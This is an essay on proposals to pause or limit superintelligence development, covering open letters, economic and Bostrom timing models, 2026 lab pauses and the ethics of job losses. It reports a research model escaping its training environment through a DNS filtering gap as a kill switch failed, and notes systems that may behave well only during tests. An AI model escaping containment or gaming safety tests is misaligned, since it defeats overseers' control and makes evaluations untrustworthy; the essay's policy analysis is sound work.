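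The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also called for new regulators, labels for synthetic content, liability for harm and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Six months was very little time for all this, given that the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

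More than 31,000 people signed an appeal from the Future of Life Institute, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In October 2025 the institute made a more radical appeal, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and extinction among the concerns.

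The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute now lists about 134,000 signatures, four times as many as for the letter.

The letter proposed a pause with a minimum length, while the statement proposed a ban with no end date. Experts disagree so sharply about superintelligence that the broad consensus needed to lift the ban might never come. Supporters can answer that nobody should build a machine if they can't convince other scientists it is safe. Developers kept building more capable models after the statement, as they had after the letter, but within about a year executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing their own limits.

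### What people could do with more time

Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence, and developers are on course to build one in five years. A five-year delay would give the researchers enough time, provided alignment research continued at the same speed. But the delay might also slow alignment research, because researchers learn a lot from studying the newest models.

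Testing takes time as well. If a system's chance of failing a safety test equalled its risk of causing a catastrophe, a system with a 50% risk would pass one test half the time but four in a row only about 6% of the time. A system with a 5% risk would pass all four about 81% of the time. Developers therefore learn much more from repeated tests than from a single one, unless the system recognises the tests and behaves well only during them.

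Governments could use a delay to negotiate. An agreement between the United States and China might require each country to let inspectors check that its largest data centres were idle, and the two countries would need time to set up such inspections. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that both a ban on superintelligence and a US–China treaty are possible.

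### Learning before an irreversible step

Delay can also give people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous while they can still abandon it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, industry by industry. The new technology improves faster, but it may have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that harms democracy. If the disaster happens, some industries that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

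In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to let the industries with the least potential for damage adopt the technology first, and the others follow as the probability of disaster falls.

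Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology justifies slower adoption when the potential damage is larger than what the technology produces. They assume that the damage a technology does if it goes wrong grows as it becomes more capable.

Suppose an industry is stuck with a technology that does $1 million of net damage in the first year, and people discount the future at 4% a year. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the total future damage is worth about $71 million today (1 / (0.04 − 0.026)). If it improves by 3.8% a year, the damage is worth $500 million. Faster improvement makes a mistake seven times as costly, while waiting one more year still costs only a year's extra output. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years at the slower rate of improvement and almost 60 at the faster one.

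The result depends on the damage being permanent. If people could get rid of the technology after 20 years, the two totals would be about $17 million and $20 million, and the speed of improvement would hardly matter. In the model, faster improvement speeds up adoption when the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that their inputs are very uncertain.

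Without regulation, firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Those with the most harmful uses may even adopt it first. For example, AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax would delay all firms without changing which ones adopt first, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

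The model supports slower adoption more directly than slower research, because it assumes the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Applying the argument to superintelligence requires the further assumption that building the system could be the irreversible step. People might also learn less from years without harm than the model assumes. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, ten safe years below that level provide little evidence about what happens above it.

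The economist Joshua Gans argues that making firms liable for harm often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability could work for chatbots in schools, but not for a disaster that left nobody able to sue.

### How a pause could go wrong

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, many of those who died during a pause in its development would otherwise have lived much longer.

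Rivals might also keep developing AI during a pause. A company six months ahead of its competitors can pause for four months and keep its lead, but a three-year pause would need an agreement with them. If a government stopped civilian research but exempted its armed forces, the work might continue in secret, with more emphasis on weapons.

AI might improve suddenly when a pause ended. Suppose developers stop training larger models for three years, while the supply of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each double every year. A developer could then start a training run with 64 times the effective computing power of the last one (2³ × 2³). People would have had no experience with systems of intermediate capability. A pause that also covered chips and algorithms would reduce this danger, but would be much harder for governments to enforce.

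Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists these problems and several others. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A temporary ban may become permanent. If people ignore warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to those who gave them. The 2023 letter is a partial test of that last worry. Developers ignored it and no catastrophe followed, but the institute's 2025 statement still attracted far more signatures.

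Bostrom thinks the danger depends on who pauses. A leading company can give up some of its lead without any new authority to enforce the pause, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Government bans can last longer but are harder to design and to lift. An international prohibition could stop work from moving elsewhere, but enforcing it might require a powerful global authority that would itself be dangerous.

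### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom also works out how long people now alive should want to wait. He compares humanity to a heart patient who needs risky surgery. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

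*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today (0.2), *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105, the continuous equivalent of 10% a year). With these values, the wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. If the risk today is 50%, the wait is 9.4 years.

In both cases the launch happens when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by just under two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

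This result comes mainly from the prospect of living for 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months. The result also depends on the speed of safety research. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if researchers removed only 1% of the risk each year, launching at once would be best even at a 50% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

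In a later version of Bostrom's model, safety research moves fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. This would require developers to pause just when the system has become most valuable to them.

The calculation deliberately ignores future generations. When Bostrom counted them in 2003, he concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile. In a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he described the focus on existing people as one possible part of a more plausible view. He also agreed that people care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending.

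Even if only people now alive are counted, expected years of life may be the wrong measure. In Bostrom's model, as in Jones's, an 18.6% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 1.5 billion people. Few people would approve of a launch that was certain to kill that many, however long the survivors lived.

People's interests also differ with how long they have left to live. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk falls to about 13%, while someone with eight years left should accept a risk of 54%. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about surviving until 65.

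### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after one of its models had got out of a restricted environment. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

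On September 20, a research model escaped its training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS (the internet's address system), and OpenAI's kill switch failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

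These pauses show that a developer can stop when it has a specific fault to fix. They are weaker evidence that one would stop for years while researchers looked for a way to align a superintelligence. The September pause lasted 11 days, whereas the 2023 letter asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that autumn for developers to coordinate on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

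In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed "common limits". Each developer would promise not to train models beyond a certain level until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested setting the limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published the company's loss figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore keep within a loss limit and still train a model to be much better at hacking.

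Under a limit on computing power, developers could still improve their models through better algorithms, which Kaplan writes have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Such improvements also make a sudden jump in capabilities after a badly designed pause more plausible.

Amodei wants legal limits as well as voluntary ones. His proposals include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He answers the objection that China would not stop by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that reply but criticises Anthropic for racing to superintelligence while it tries to set an example of responsibility. He considers the standards Anthropic is setting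 far too low.

### Where protecting workers and preventing extinction part

A pause in frontier training would not stop a translation agency from replacing its staff with software it already has, and could even speed up the layoffs. The signatories of the 2023 letter did not want to stop all AI development, and asked developers to work on making existing systems more accurate and robust. If an agency keeps a translator because the software still makes mistakes, she may lose her job sooner once engineers work on fixing those mistakes instead of building new models.

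A long pause would do more for people whose work AI cannot yet do. An electrician might keep her job until robots can rewire a house. A pause that delayed the AI needed to control those robots would give her more time, but only if it lasted for years.

A tax on automation has the opposite gap. It would raise the cost of replacing a bank's clerks, but a developer could keep training a dangerous model with investors' money. If the developer used the model only for its own research, there might be no customer to tax.

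The two policies still affect each other through money. If a tax slowed sales of AI to employers, investors might fund fewer data centres. Bostrom observes that chip export controls, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder would probably slow AI progress somewhat, even if governments adopted them for other reasons. But a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions may keep to its plans even if sales to employers slow.

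Requiring a licence to train very capable systems would address the risk of extinction more directly, while a gradual tax would give workers more time to adjust. A government that wanted both results would probably need both policies.

### Could anger over lost jobs lower existential risk?

Someone who fears extinction from AI might see an advantage in mass layoffs, because voters angry at AI companies over lost jobs would push governments to slow AI down, giving researchers more time to make it safe. Some evidence supports this idea. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and messages about jobs did best in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues.

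The weakest step in the argument is from public anger to laws that slow AI development, because a displaced translator may demand retraining or wage support instead of limits on frontier laboratories. A government that funded these benefits by taxing AI would also come to depend on the revenue, and might be reluctant to shrink the industry. The anger could come too late, because an AI able to displace millions of people may already be close to one that nobody can control.

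Mass unemployment could also make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom warns that agitation for a pause may turn some people violent and polarise opinion until institutions can no longer pass careful safety laws. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a wave of layoffs has a 20% chance of leading to a treaty that halves it, the layoffs lower the risk by one percentage point. But if they also have a 20% chance of causing turmoil that raises the risk to 15%, the gain disappears. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is unclear whether job losses would raise or lower the risk.

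A person can predict that anger over job losses will slow AI development without wanting anyone to lose a job. Similarly, a road engineer can expect a fatal crash to lead to a lower speed limit, and welcome the limit, without welcoming the crash. Predicting the effect of layoffs is different from welcoming them, or from opposing help for displaced workers to keep them angry enough to protest.

The moral objection is that this treats the people harmed merely as a means to an end, which Immanuel Kant held nobody may do. A campaigner who hopes for layoffs needs the translator to suffer, because the translator would have no reason to march if she found an equally good job the next day. Her loss is part of the plan rather than a side effect, and she never agreed to it.

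A defender can reply that extinction would kill the translator too, so the plan also serves her interests. If a million lost jobs were the only way to save eight billion lives, many people would accept the loss as the lesser evil. But the campaigner would have to show that the layoffs would probably work and that nothing less harmful would. Neither is true at present, because the effect of layoffs on the risk is uncertain and voters who still have their jobs already support safety standards that would slow AI down.

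The same objection does not apply to helping a displaced worker speak for herself. If a translator has already lost her job, a campaigner can support her claim for unemployment pay and ask whether she would testify for a law on frontier AI training. She gets the help whether or not she agrees to testify.
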